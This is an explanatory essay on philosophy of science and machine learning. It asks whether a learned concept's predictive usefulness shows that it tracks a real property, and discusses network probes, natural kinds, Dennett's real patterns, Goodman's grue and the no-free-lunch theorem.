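# Does the predictive usefulness of a learned concept show that it tracks a real property?

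## What does it mean for a learned concept to track a real property?

A learned concept is a summary variable or category that a learner forms from data and uses to predict. Both people and artificial neural networks, the machine-learning systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, form such concepts. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a concept's predictive success shows. Some take it as evidence that the concept corresponds to something real, while others think it shows only that the grouping is useful to a certain learner with certain data. The disagreement now matters in practice because researchers find variables inside trained networks that resemble human concepts and that nobody programmed in.

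A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, yet one number, the temperature, is enough to predict whether the air will warm or cool a spoon. Constellations also helped people to predict. According to the International Astronomical Union's *The Constellations*, the Egyptians watched the sky to anticipate the flood of the Nile, and the Inuit to anticipate the return of the Sun. But the stars in most constellations have no physical connection with one another. Most people would call temperature a real property of the air and a constellation a way of dividing up the view from Earth. Both are useful, so usefulness alone does not explain the difference.

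### How a network comes to have a concept

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed function to the result and passes the output on. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the predictions are useless. A training algorithm measures how far each prediction is from the correct answer, using a formula called the loss function, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

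The training procedure does not specify concepts such as wheels or fur. If some units come to respond in a characteristic way to pictures of wheels, it is because the weights that produce this response lowered the error, perhaps on pictures of cars. The concept may be represented by a single unit, but more often it is a pattern across many. The activity of a layer with *n* units is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and pictures with wheels may shift that point in roughly the same direction. Which patterns form depends on the data and on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the same data.

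Researchers look for such a direction with a probe, a small, simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activity. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The researcher collects images with and without the concept, runs them through the trained network, and records the activity of one layer. If **a** is the list of activities for an image, the probe computes **w** · **a** + *b* and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. The researcher fits **w** and *b* so that the probe sorts the images as well as possible, and the vector **w** is then the concept's direction. The researcher then adds a little of **w** to the activity, or subtracts it, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. With this method, Kim and colleagues found that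 one image classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines.

That last step matters because a network can carry information that it never uses. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change the predictions that involve the concept. A probe that merely sorts images well meets only the first condition. It can also find the wrong concept. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the researcher's image set, a probe for "basketball" may pick out the direction for "orange".

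### Three signs that a concept is more than a convenience

People who think a learned concept tracks a real property usually cite one of three signs: it compresses the data, it extends to new cases, or many learners arrive at it.

A concept is compressive if it shortens the description of the data, even after adding the length of the concept's own description. Temperature is extremely compressive, for a physical reason. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. The collisions magnify even a tiny uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds until the original detail is useless for prediction. Only the conserved quantities remain useful, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. A few numbers therefore contain nearly all the information that matters to an observer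 some distance away or some time later. Constellations are also compressive, but only modestly. A sailor can remember a few dozen figures instead of several hundred separate stars, but the figures give almost no help in describing properties of the stars such as their ages or distances.

A concept is projectible if people can reasonably extend the regularities they have observed in it to cases they have not observed. Water at 90°C scalds in a copper pan and in a glass one, and will do so next year. A constellation projects more narrowly. It will return in the same season with the same shape, because its stars barely shift relative to each other within a lifetime, but an astronomer who learns the age of one star can usually infer nothing about the age of another. Freiesleben finds evidence of projection in transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained for one task to a related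 one with little new data. This works well, which it would not if the network had learned only accidental features of its first set of images.

The remaining sign is that different learners converge on the same concept, or on concepts that translate into one another. Mercury and electrical thermometers work on different principles but give the same readings. As evidence of convergence among people, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites how quickly babies learn words. Babies need only a handful of examples, so they must have mostly singled out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Cultures on several continents also picked out the same groups of stars, such as the Pleiades and Orion's Belt.

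### Four claims, and a fifth for ethics

"This concept tracks a real property" can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The concept tracks a regularity in the training data. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The snow did help to sort those photographs, whatever it shows about the animals.
2. The concept tracks a regularity in the world behind the data, which would turn up again if somebody else gathered new data in another way. Networks can recognise sweaters by a fine texture that people ignore, and the texture is a dependable cue in ordinary photographs.
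3. The concept tracks a natural kind, a category whose boundaries the structure of the world sets, and not only our interests. The chemical elements are the usual example, though philosophers disagree about what qualifies a category.
4. The concept tracks a property that does not depend on minds. A mind-dependent property exists only because of what people think, feel or do. The price of wheat is one: economists can study and predict it, but with no people there would be no price. A gold atom would have 79 protons in any case.

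The ranking of the strongest claims is only approximate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that scientists often group mind-independent properties into kinds by convention. For example, astronomers may choose where to draw the line between "massive" stars and the rest, even though a star's mass does not depend on them. Mind-independence is therefore the strongest claim only when combined with natural-kind status, as the claim that a category reflects a division in the world and would exist without us.

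In ethics, one must also show that the property a concept tracks is the moral one. Suppose a network has a concept that sorts actions into wrong and permissible much as people do, and researchers show that it tracks how much suffering an action causes. Suffering is a real property, but anyone who concludes that the network has found wrongness must still show that wrongness is the same thing as causing suffering, or at least that the concept refers to wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes moral naturalists as realists who take moral facts to be natural facts, so they can accept that some claim of this kind is true. G. E. Moore, who argued against naturalism in *Principia Ethica* (1903), could not accept one. More accurate predictions about suffering would not settle this disagreement.

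Constellations illustrate how evidence can support a weaker claim without supporting a stronger one. In *Perceptual grouping explains similarities in constellations across cultures*, Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) collected 605 star groups from 27 cultures. They scored each group from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched its nearest counterpart in each culture, averaged across cultures, and counted it as recurring if it scored at least 0.2. By that measure, 28% of the groups recur. The Pleiades (0.66) and Orion's Belt (0.65) scored highest.

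They then wrote a program that groups stars without using information about any culture. It draws links between neighbouring stars and makes a link stronger when the stars are bright and appear close together, allowing for how crowded that part of the sky is. It discards all but the strongest links, and the groups of stars that remain joined are its constellations. The program captured 98% of the recurring groups. The threshold for this was low, a match of 0.2 at the best of 2,000 cut-offs, but the fit is often much better. Of the 26 distinct groups that meet the threshold in the published ranking, the program reproduces 14 exactly.

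So the agreement between cultures does reflect something outside any one of them: certain stars look bright and close together to people on Earth. This supports the claim about a regularity in the world, but not the claim about natural kinds. One of the 14 exact matches, the Southern Pointers, consists of two bright stars, Alpha and Beta Centauri. The first is about four light years away and the second several hundred, so they would not look like a pair from another part of the galaxy. The Pleiades are a true star cluster, but the program picked out both groups by the same rule, using brightness and apparent position without any information about distance. To tell the cluster from the chance alignment, an astronomer has to measure how far away the stars are and how they move, because the number of cultures that drew a figure doesn't show whether its stars are physically related.

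Agreement can also come from copying. Peoples have always exchanged star lore, as the IAU points out. Kemp and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the systems their program captures well come from widely separated regions. But people in all 27 cultures had the same vantage point and the same kind of visual system, and that alone may explain why they agree. Networks trained in similar ways on similar data may agree for the same reason.

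### Realism and instrumentalism

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories give true or approximately true descriptions of the world, including the parts we cannot perceive unaided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of minds, statements about unobservable things are literally true or false, and science gives us knowledge of those things. A realist about the temperature of a gas believes that molecules exist and move as the theory describes, and that physicists know this. Realists generally reserve this trust for mature theories, and many look for success with novel predictions. They accept that even a good theory may turn out to be wrong. Their best-known argument is that predictive success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.

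Instrumentalism is the view that theories and concepts are tools for prediction, whose success need not reveal what exists. In its traditional form, it denies that statements about unobservable things have any literal meaning, and treats talk of molecules as a way to predict one set of observations from another. Many philosophers now use the word more loosely, so that someone can be an instrumentalist about constellations and a realist about temperature. Nearly everybody is an instrumentalist about constellations, since a sailor can steer by the Southern Cross without believing that there is a cross. An instrumentalist about a network's concepts would add that training rewards only lower error. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, looked for such attitudes in five machine-learning papers and judged that three treat learned representations as constructions of the model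 and its training, while none treats them as structures discovered in nature. Because one person classified only five papers, the result is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how common these attitudes are.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, expect learned concepts to match features of the world. Wentworth made this expectation precise in the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he divides into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will come to use approximately the same concepts.

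Wentworth gives the example of a sled on a slope. Countless things might affect its speed, including the phase of the moon or a blessing on the hill, but controlling about a dozen variables makes the speed repeatable. He considers the hypothesis an empirical claim, and when he proposed it he wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist. He and David Lorell have since developed a mathematical version using natural latents, which are hidden variables that, once known, make the parts of a system independent of each other and that can be recovered from any single part. Their standard example is temperature. A related proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve.

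The hope about human values starts from the observation that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the quantum state of anything. To get an AI system to pursue human goals, people must express those goals in concepts the system shares and be able to locate those concepts inside it. If the hypothesis is right, a system trained only to predict will already have these concepts. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth further argues that any model with enough general predictive power must contain a model of human values, because it has to predict the people who hold them. The main difficulty would then be finding that model of human values inside the larger one.

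This reasoning has two gaps. First, "tree" and "person" are inputs to human values, and they could be natural abstractions even if the values themselves are a complicated function of them that no compact summary captures. Second, even an excellent model of human values would track what people care about, which is a regularity in human psychology and behaviour. Someone would still have to argue that "good" refers to this regularity.

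## What makes a category a real kind rather than a useful grouping?

Philosophers widely accept that the members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties, while the members of an arbitrary grouping have little in common beyond the property that defines it. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, illustrates the difference with beryllium, which is both the element with four protons in its nucleus and one of the elements whose English names begin with b. Anyone who knows that a lump of metal is beryllium can predict that it, like any other lump of beryllium, will melt at 1,560 kelvin, but knowing that an element's name begins with b supports almost no predictions.

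Philosophers disagree about why a kind's properties go together, and some doubt that there has to be a reason. Their answers determine how strongly a concept's predictive success supports the claim that it picks out a real kind. Someone who thinks that every kind has a hidden essence will treat that success as a clue that there may be one, while someone who thinks that a kind is simply a grouping that supports reliable predictions will treat it as most of the proof.

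### Essences and natural properties

Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence, a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Khalidi lists three conditions they often add: the kind has its essence necessarily, in every possible situation where it exists; the essence is intrinsic, so a thing has it regardless of its relations to other things; and the essence consists in microscopic structure.

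Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam popularized this view in the 1970s. They argued that people can refer to a kind even when every description they associate with it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* recounts Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. The inhabitants call it "water", but Putnam judged that they are referring to a different substance than we are. The everyday concept of a clear, drinkable liquid would be equally useful on both planets, even though applying it to both would group two kinds as one.

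Chemical elements suit essentialism best. A hydrogen atom has one proton, and this structure explains how hydrogen bonds with other elements and why it burns. No atom has between one and two protons, so chemists do not have to decide where to draw the line between hydrogen and helium. Brian Ellis, a later essentialist, took this discreteness as scientific evidence that the world is divided into kinds with essences.

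Biological species are the main difficulty for the view that real kinds have essences. Biologists have found no trait that all and only the members of a species share, and mutation or random drift could remove any they did find. Ellis therefore restricted natural kinds to the more fundamental sciences. Khalidi objects that this relies on philosophical tradition and intuition to dismiss most of the categories scientists use. Even in chemistry it can be hard to say which structure is the essence. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of protons but differ in how radioactive they are. Liquid water contains several kinds of ion as well as H₂O molecules, and its familiar properties come from the interactions among them.

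An essentialist therefore cannot conclude much from prediction alone. Biologists predict successfully with species, which on Ellis's view are not natural kinds. Ordinary concepts can also be useful without following the supposed essence. Khalidi's encyclopedia article *Natural Kinds* (2024) describes experiments by the psychologist Barbara Malt, whose participants counted sewer water as water but not tea or saliva, even though they believed that tea and saliva were almost entirely H₂O and that sewer water contained much less. For an essentialist, a concept's usefulness is a reason to investigate what underlying features its instances share, and the case for a real kind depends on what that investigation finds.

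In the 1980s, David Lewis started from properties instead of kinds. He proposed that a small number of properties, such as mass and charge in physics, are perfectly natural. Things that share one of them resemble each other in a real respect, and together these properties are just enough to describe the world completely. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Having four protons is therefore more natural than having an English name that begins with b, because the definition of the second property would have to cover the English language.

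Lewis's scale explains why some divisions seem deeper than others without requiring a sharp line between real and unreal. But it ranks many successful concepts low. A definition of "infection" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, while "electron or proton with a speed below 12 metres per second" has a fairly short definition but is useless. The length of a definition also depends on the language used. And a natural property doesn't always bring others with it. Khalidi points out that his laptop and a pineapple he once bought each have a mass of one kilogram, and that nothing else follows about either of them. So predictive success is good evidence of naturalness in fundamental physics, where the candidates are few and basic, but weak evidence of it for a concept that a network has learned from photographs or text.

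### Clusters and the mechanisms behind them

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, kept species as a model case but gave up the demand for an essence. On his account, a kind consists of a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. A member can lack some of the properties. In species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding spreads genes between populations and helps keep the animals alike in form, physiology and behaviour. Boyd expected the boundaries between species to blur, because a new species arises through intermediate populations. A definition that assigned every animal to exactly one species would misrepresent evolution.

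Boyd's argument for linking kinds to causes begins with a problem he found in John Locke. Suppose every tested sample of a substance has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. The tests support a prediction about the next sample only if there is reason to think it has a similar structure. People who had drawn the category's boundaries arbitrarily would have no such reason. Boyd concluded that successful induction always depends on fitting categories to the causal structure of the world, which people have to learn to do from experience. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain few conventional elements, while the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary because nobody needs that category for induction.

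If Boyd is right, a concept's predictive success is evidence of a mechanism but may not show which one. He thought empiricists could accept this argument, provided they understood "causal structure" in their own more modest way, as David Hume did.

The usual objection to requiring a common mechanism is that some good categories don't have one. Khalidi gives the example of female and male. In humans, sex depends mainly on the X and Y chromosomes, but in many reptiles it depends on the environment, often temperature. Physicists also know of no mechanism inside an electron that produces its properties.

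Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary to keep the members of a kind alike. A thermostat is a mechanism for keeping a room at an even temperature, but it can fail to do so if its wiring is unreliable. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are so similar that biologists first thought them physically identical, yet the two species are reproductively isolated, so interbreeding cannot be what keeps them alike. Slater suggests that such similarities may last simply because nothing has disrupted them.

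One reason philosophers wanted a mechanism is that a regularity can be a coincidence. Slater discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that comes up red fifty times in a row. Anyone who knows that the wheel is fair has no reason to expect red on the next spin. Peacocke concluded that induction requires some condition that explains the regularity. Slater thinks the regularity only needs to be stable, whatever makes it so. The run of reds is not stable, since a slightly different push would have broken it.

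Slater defines the stability he has in mind with a comparison to a clique of friends. If three of them are at the shopping centre, the other two are probably there as well. A cluster of properties is stable in this sense if two conditions hold:

- For many selections of properties from the cluster, a thing that has those properties probably has the cluster as a whole.
- This would still be true if circumstances were different in ways that matter to the science in question.

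The definition covers both electrons, whose properties go together without exception, and species, whose properties go together loosely. The second condition is the controversial one, because it lets researchers' interests help determine what counts as a kind. An ecologist who studies a species over a few decades can ignore what would have happened if its remote ancestors had evolved differently, but other biologists may not be able to. The same grouping can therefore be a kind for one science and not for another, and Slater accepts that there may be no general answer to which kinds exist. He responds to the charge of anti-realism by arguing that researchers can still be wrong, because once they have settled what they want to know, it is not up to them whether the properties cluster stably.

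On this view, lasting predictive usefulness is close to what makes something a kind. Success on one dataset would not be enough, because the second condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances. Khalidi, citing the philosopher Olivier Lemeire, objects that clustering alone may support induction but does not provide explanations.

Khalidi defines kinds by their causal relations but doesn't require these to form a mechanism. He describes kinds as nodes in causal networks, where one or a few properties cause many others and the same arrangement recurs in different places. Beryllium's atomic number and atomic weight together are responsible for most of its other properties, given the right background conditions (a single atom, for example, has no melting point). Female and male also qualify as kinds because they have similar causes and effects across many species, even though different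 mechanisms produce them. Giraffes qualify because they resemble one another through inheriting copies of the same genes, and descent is a causal process, although it is not a mechanism inside each animal.

Critics have found this account both too strict and too generous. It seems too strict for electrons, whose mass, charge and spin occur together for no known cause. Khalidi concedes this, but answers that causal explanation may have to stop somewhere and that these three properties cause the rest of an electron's behaviour. The account seems too generous because it counts any property that regularly causes one other property as a very simple kind, which Khalidi also accepts.

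Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon raise a harder case, in which microbiologists classify bacteria by a set of measured features without looking for causes. Khalidi replies, again following Lemeire, that this classification is merely convenient and that some of the scientists who use it call it arbitrary. This reply protects his account but weakens the argument from usefulness to reality, because a whole profession can find a category useful enough to adopt even though, on Khalidi's view, it doesn't name a kind. So predictive success is evidence of causal structure only after someone has ruled out convenience as the explanation.

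### Many classifications at once

Plato compared good classification to a skilled butcher cutting a carcass at the joints. But British and American butchers cut up the same animal differently, and neither tradition is mistaken. John Dupré thinks scientific classification is often like this. He calls his view promiscuous realism. It holds that the same things can be sorted in many overlapping ways, which can all be real. For example, botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping that is informative about their ancestry but doesn't help a cook.

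The view works well for biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of organisms that feed on decaying matter, a group that includes fungi, worms and some bacteria. Ecologists can generalise about this group in ways they could not about any one branch of the evolutionary tree. Anyone who insisted on a single correct classification would have to reject either the ecologists' groups or the evolutionary biologists'.

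The risk is that "real" could come to mean only "useful to somebody". Dupré allows even everyday categories to be natural kinds, and he lets many practical and scientific interests help determine which ones matter. A realist can answer, as the philosopher P. D. Magnus does, that the world has more real divisions than anyone could use. Our interests then determine which divisions we notice, but the divisions exist regardless. If so, a concept that predicts well probably tracks one of them. Its success would not show that it is better than a rival concept that divides the same things differently, or that a learner with other purposes should come to share it.

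### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked whether beliefs are real. People predict one another's behaviour very well by attributing beliefs and desires. They can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, though working it out from the photons and neurotransmitters involved would be hopeless. Dennett doubted that neuroscientists would find a separate brain structure for each belief, but he argued that beliefs could still be real as patterns in what people do. Under his general test, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the raw record, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

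Dennett illustrated the test with six images of 900 dots each. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones and so on, to form vertical stripes, and adding random noise at ratios from 1% to 50%. Recording every dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, stating the rule for the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. In one image the noise was so heavy that the rule saved nothing, and Dennett was reluctant to say that the stripes were still there, even though he knew how the program had made the image.

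The arithmetic is easier to follow with a larger image. Take 10,000 cells in black and white stripes, and suppose that someone has flipped 1% of them at random. The raw record takes 10,000 bits. One could state the rule and then give the address of each of the 100 flipped cells. An address takes 14 bits, so the exceptions would cost 1,400 bits. A better method makes use of the fact that exceptions are rare. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A cell that follows the rule has a probability of 0.99 and costs about 0.0145 bits, while a flipped cell has a probability of 0.01 and costs about 6.64 bits. (A cell can cost less than one bit because the code handles long runs of cells together.) The total is

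9,900 × 0.0145 + 100 × 6.64 ≈ 808 bits.

The rule might take another 100 bits. The full description would then be about 900 bits, less than a tenth of the raw record.

This calculation also shows how closely compression and prediction are related. The number of bits needed for each cell depends on the probability the describer gave to its actual value, so better predictions make the description shorter. If 25% of the cells are flipped, the exceptions take about 8,100 bits to describe. At 50%, they take the full 10,000, so the rule saves nothing. A 100-bit rule stops shortening the total description when about 44% of the cells are flipped.

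Whether a pattern is worth stating also depends on the amount of data. With a third of the cells flipped, the stripes save roughly 77 bits in an image of 900 cells, which may be fewer than it takes to state the rule. In an image of 10,000 cells, they save about 850. Dennett regarded each image as part of an indefinitely larger body of data, and in a large enough body even a faint regularity is worth stating. A coincidence in a small sample will usually stop saving bits as more data come in. The snow behind the huskies helped a classifier sort one set of photographs, but it would stop helping if new photographs showed huskies indoors.

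Dennett's test works in cases where it would be odd to look for an essence. In the Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway, cells on a grid turn on and off according to one simple rule. A five-cell pattern called a glider re-forms every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Gliders do not appear in the rule, but a person who sees one can predict where it will be in forty steps without calculating the state of every cell, if nothing gets in its way.

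Dennett accepted that two different patterns in the same data can both be real, a view many realists would reject. One person may find a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and both may make money by betting on what comes next. He applied this even to interpretations of a person's mind. Two observers could attribute different beliefs to a woman named Ella and disagree about whether she will kill herself, although their long-run records of prediction are equally good. In his view, there might be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really hers. He declined to say whether this made him a realist or an instrumentalist. He did insist that the test rules out some patterns, such as the elaborate ones astrologers see in events, because nobody has got rich by betting on them.

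### Does compression make reality too cheap?

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition of a real pattern in 2007. According to Suñé and Martínez's *Real patterns and indispensability*, it adds two requirements. A real pattern has to be projectible, which for Ladyman and Ross means that one can use it to calculate things nobody has yet observed. It also has to be non-redundant, meaning that a description of the data would be incomplete without it. Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of program length. A pattern is real if it carries information about some set of data and no simpler pattern can reproduce the whole set.

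They then show that the definition counts some strings that are partly junk as patterns. Suppose the data consist of three random strings of 200 megabytes each, written one after another and then repeated in the same order, for a total of 1,200 megabytes. The first string is a genuine pattern because it occurs twice. If another 200 megabytes of random digits are added to a copy of that string, half of the result is junk, but it still meets the definition. It carries information about the data, and nothing simpler than it can reproduce all the data, since that takes at least 600 megabytes.

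Suñé and Martínez repair the fault by comparing patterns with one another. Let *K*(*D*|*P*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data *D* when it has the pattern *P* as an input. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern *P* such that

*K*(*D*|*P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D*|*P*).

Anyone who already has *P* gains nothing from *Q*. For example, the 200-megabyte string makes its padded version dispensable. A pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one set of data.

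But Suñé and Martínez's definition of a real pattern is still easy to satisfy. They point out that any random string becomes a real pattern if someone writes it twice and calls the result a dataset. They answer that only data from actual empirical research should count, but they leave open what qualifies. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that compression can show a pattern is real only once someone has judged that the data qualify. This matters for neural networks because people select, clean and sometimes duplicate the training data. If the same advertisement appears in a training set ten thousand times, its exact wording compresses the set extremely well.

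McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, draws a more radical conclusion. One can subtract any series of numbers from a dataset, call that series the pattern and call the remainder noise, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the data. Scientists do use several at once. In measurements of the height of the sea's surface, oceanographers find these patterns, among others:

- The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates.
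- It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's gravity is uneven.
- It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Tides, currents, winds and differences in salinity all contribute to local variations of this sort.

McAllister argues that none of the proposed criteria separates real patterns from spurious ones, and that if any pattern is real then all of them are. The oceanographers' example supports only the weaker claim that one dataset can contain many real patterns, because the oceanographers could name a physical cause for each one. Dennett's test also excludes most of the possible ways to divide the data into a pattern and a remainder. If someone subtracts a random series from the sea heights, recording the series and the remainder takes more bits than recording the heights themselves.

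The objection is stronger against the claim that compression is enough to make something a natural kind. Constellations pass Dennett's test as patterns in the view from Earth, but that does not make them natural kinds. Suñé and Martínez use "real" in a comparatively soft sense, for a pattern present in a set of data, and leave open whether such patterns support any stronger realism about objects or kinds.

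### What predictive success would show on each account

The table assumes a concept that has predicted well on new cases as well as on the data it came from.

| Account | What makes a category real | What predictive usefulness shows |
|---|---|---|
| Essences (Kripke, Putnam, Ellis) | All and only its members share an essence, usually a microscopic structure | Weak evidence, and a reason to look for the structure |
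| Natural properties (Lewis) | It has a short definition in terms of the most basic properties | Weak evidence, except in fundamental physics |
| Homeostatic property clusters | Its properties tend to occur together, and mechanisms keep them together | Evidence of an underlying mechanism |
| Stable property clusters | Some of its properties reliably indicate the rest, in the circumstances that matter to a science | Nearly constitutes reality, relative to that science |
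| Nodes in causal networks | Its central properties cause many others, in an arrangement that recurs | Evidence of causal structure, if the category is more than a convenience |
| Promiscuous realism (Dupré) | It marks one of many real and overlapping divisions | Evidence of a real division, but not of a uniquely correct one |
| Real patterns | It shortens the description of the data | Constitutes reality, if the savings exceed the cost of stating the pattern |
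| Real patterns, stricter version (Ladyman and Ross) | It also extends to unobserved cases, and no simpler pattern makes it redundant | Constitutes reality only if the pattern is also indispensable |

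## Why do some concepts carry over to new cases and others fail?

A concept can have a perfect record and still fail on the next case. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this problem had no solution and did not need one. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, explains that Goodman thought people could justify the rules of induction the same way they justify the rules of deduction, by checking that the rules match the inferences people accept in practice.

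The rules of induction are hard to state. A green emerald seems to support "all emeralds are green", but Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that not every generalisation is supported by its instances.

### Green and grue

An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An object can therefore be grue without changing colour.

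Call something grue if it is first seen before 2030 and green, or first seen later and blue. Suppose people examine 1,000 emeralds before 2030 and find that all of them are green. All 1,000 are also grue, so they are instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second generalisation implies that emeralds first seen after that date will be blue, which nobody expects. In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and his new riddle of induction is to explain why.

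An obvious explanation for why "grue" fails to carry over is that it mentions a date. Goodman replied by defining a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before 2030, or green and not observed before then.

| | Someone observes it before 2030 | Nobody observes it before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue** | bleen | grue |

English speakers define "grue" and "bleen" by colour and date. But people who had grown up with those two words could define "green" as "grue and observed before 2030, or bleen and not observed before 2030". In their language, "green" is the word whose definition includes a date. Assuming that nature is uniform gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because a world in which all emeralds are grue is uniform to someone who sorts things by grue.

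Concepts that mention a time sometimes predict correctly. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) gives the example of autumn leaves, which are "green until a certain date, then red". It concludes that "grue" seems absurd only because people understand what causes emeralds to be green. But people learned about those causes by induction, and anyone can invent a grue-like rival to a causal law that has held so far.

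### Entrenchment, innate similarity and natural properties

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. A concept is entrenched if people have often used it to make predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has none, so people should extend "green" to new cases. In his view, being entrenched is what makes a category the right one. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since for all anyone knows our habits of classification are an accident of history.

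Entrenchment is also hard to measure. Scorzato (2026), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, asks whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one that physicists at CERN spent twenty years preparing. He adds that entrenchment would favour an old theory with many patches over a new one that is simple and accurate, whereas scientists prefer the new one.

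W. V. Quine looked for the answer in biology. He argued that animals must have an innate standard of similarity, in a passage quoted in the online article *Natural kind*. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike, it could never form a habit. Quine thought that natural selection had shaped this standard to fit regularities in nature, and that scientists gradually replace it with standards based on their theories, as he wrote in another passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012).

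Quine's account explains why people find "green" obvious, but natural selection can favour only what has worked so far. Ancestors who sorted fruit into grue and bleen would have eaten the same fruit as everyone else and left as many descendants, because the two ways of sorting don't differ until 2030. An innate standard of similarity is therefore evidence of what was useful to a certain kind of animal in the past.

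David Lewis's more realist solution is that induction works when people's concepts match natural properties. Green is more natural than grue, for example, because whether a stone is grue depends partly on when somebody looks at it. Scorzato objects that physicists' only reason to call quarks natural is that quarks appear in their best theories. If so, physicists cannot use naturalness to decide which theories to trust. He also points out that one can build an absurd theory from perfectly natural concepts by stating a crude law and adding a long list of exceptions. Lewis may still be right about why some inductions succeed, but people have to make successful inductions before they can discover which properties are natural.

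### Why every learner needs a bias

A machine that learns from examples has to make the same choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and found none of them tasty. Four of the 256 labellings remain possible, because each of the other two kinds may be tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts for those two kinds, it will be right about both under one labelling, about one under two labellings, and about neither under the last, so its average error across the four is one half.

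The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, generalises this result. Let *A* be any rule that takes labelled examples and returns a prediction for every possible case. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the examples leave at least one case unseen. If every possible labelling *f* counts equally, then

average over all *f* of (*A*'s error rate on the unseen cases) = 1/2.

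According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a sophisticated neural network, a coin toss and a rule that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen all score the same on unseen cases, averaged over every possible labelling. The proof resembles Goodman's construction of "grue". For any labelling, another agrees with it on all the training examples and disagrees on every unseen case. A learning algorithm receives the same examples under both, so it makes the same predictions. If 80% of its predictions for the unseen cases are right under the first labelling, 20% are right under the second. For this reason, Lauc (2018) argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* that the theorem formalises Goodman's riddle, although computer scientists usually connect it with Hume.

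The theorem does not show that all learning methods are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting every labelling equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, a learner can predict the taste of an untried kind of bowl no better than by tossing a fair coin, however many other kinds it has tried. Without the assumption, they still defend the weaker claim that every rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Each such rule therefore has an inductive bias that determines where it will succeed.

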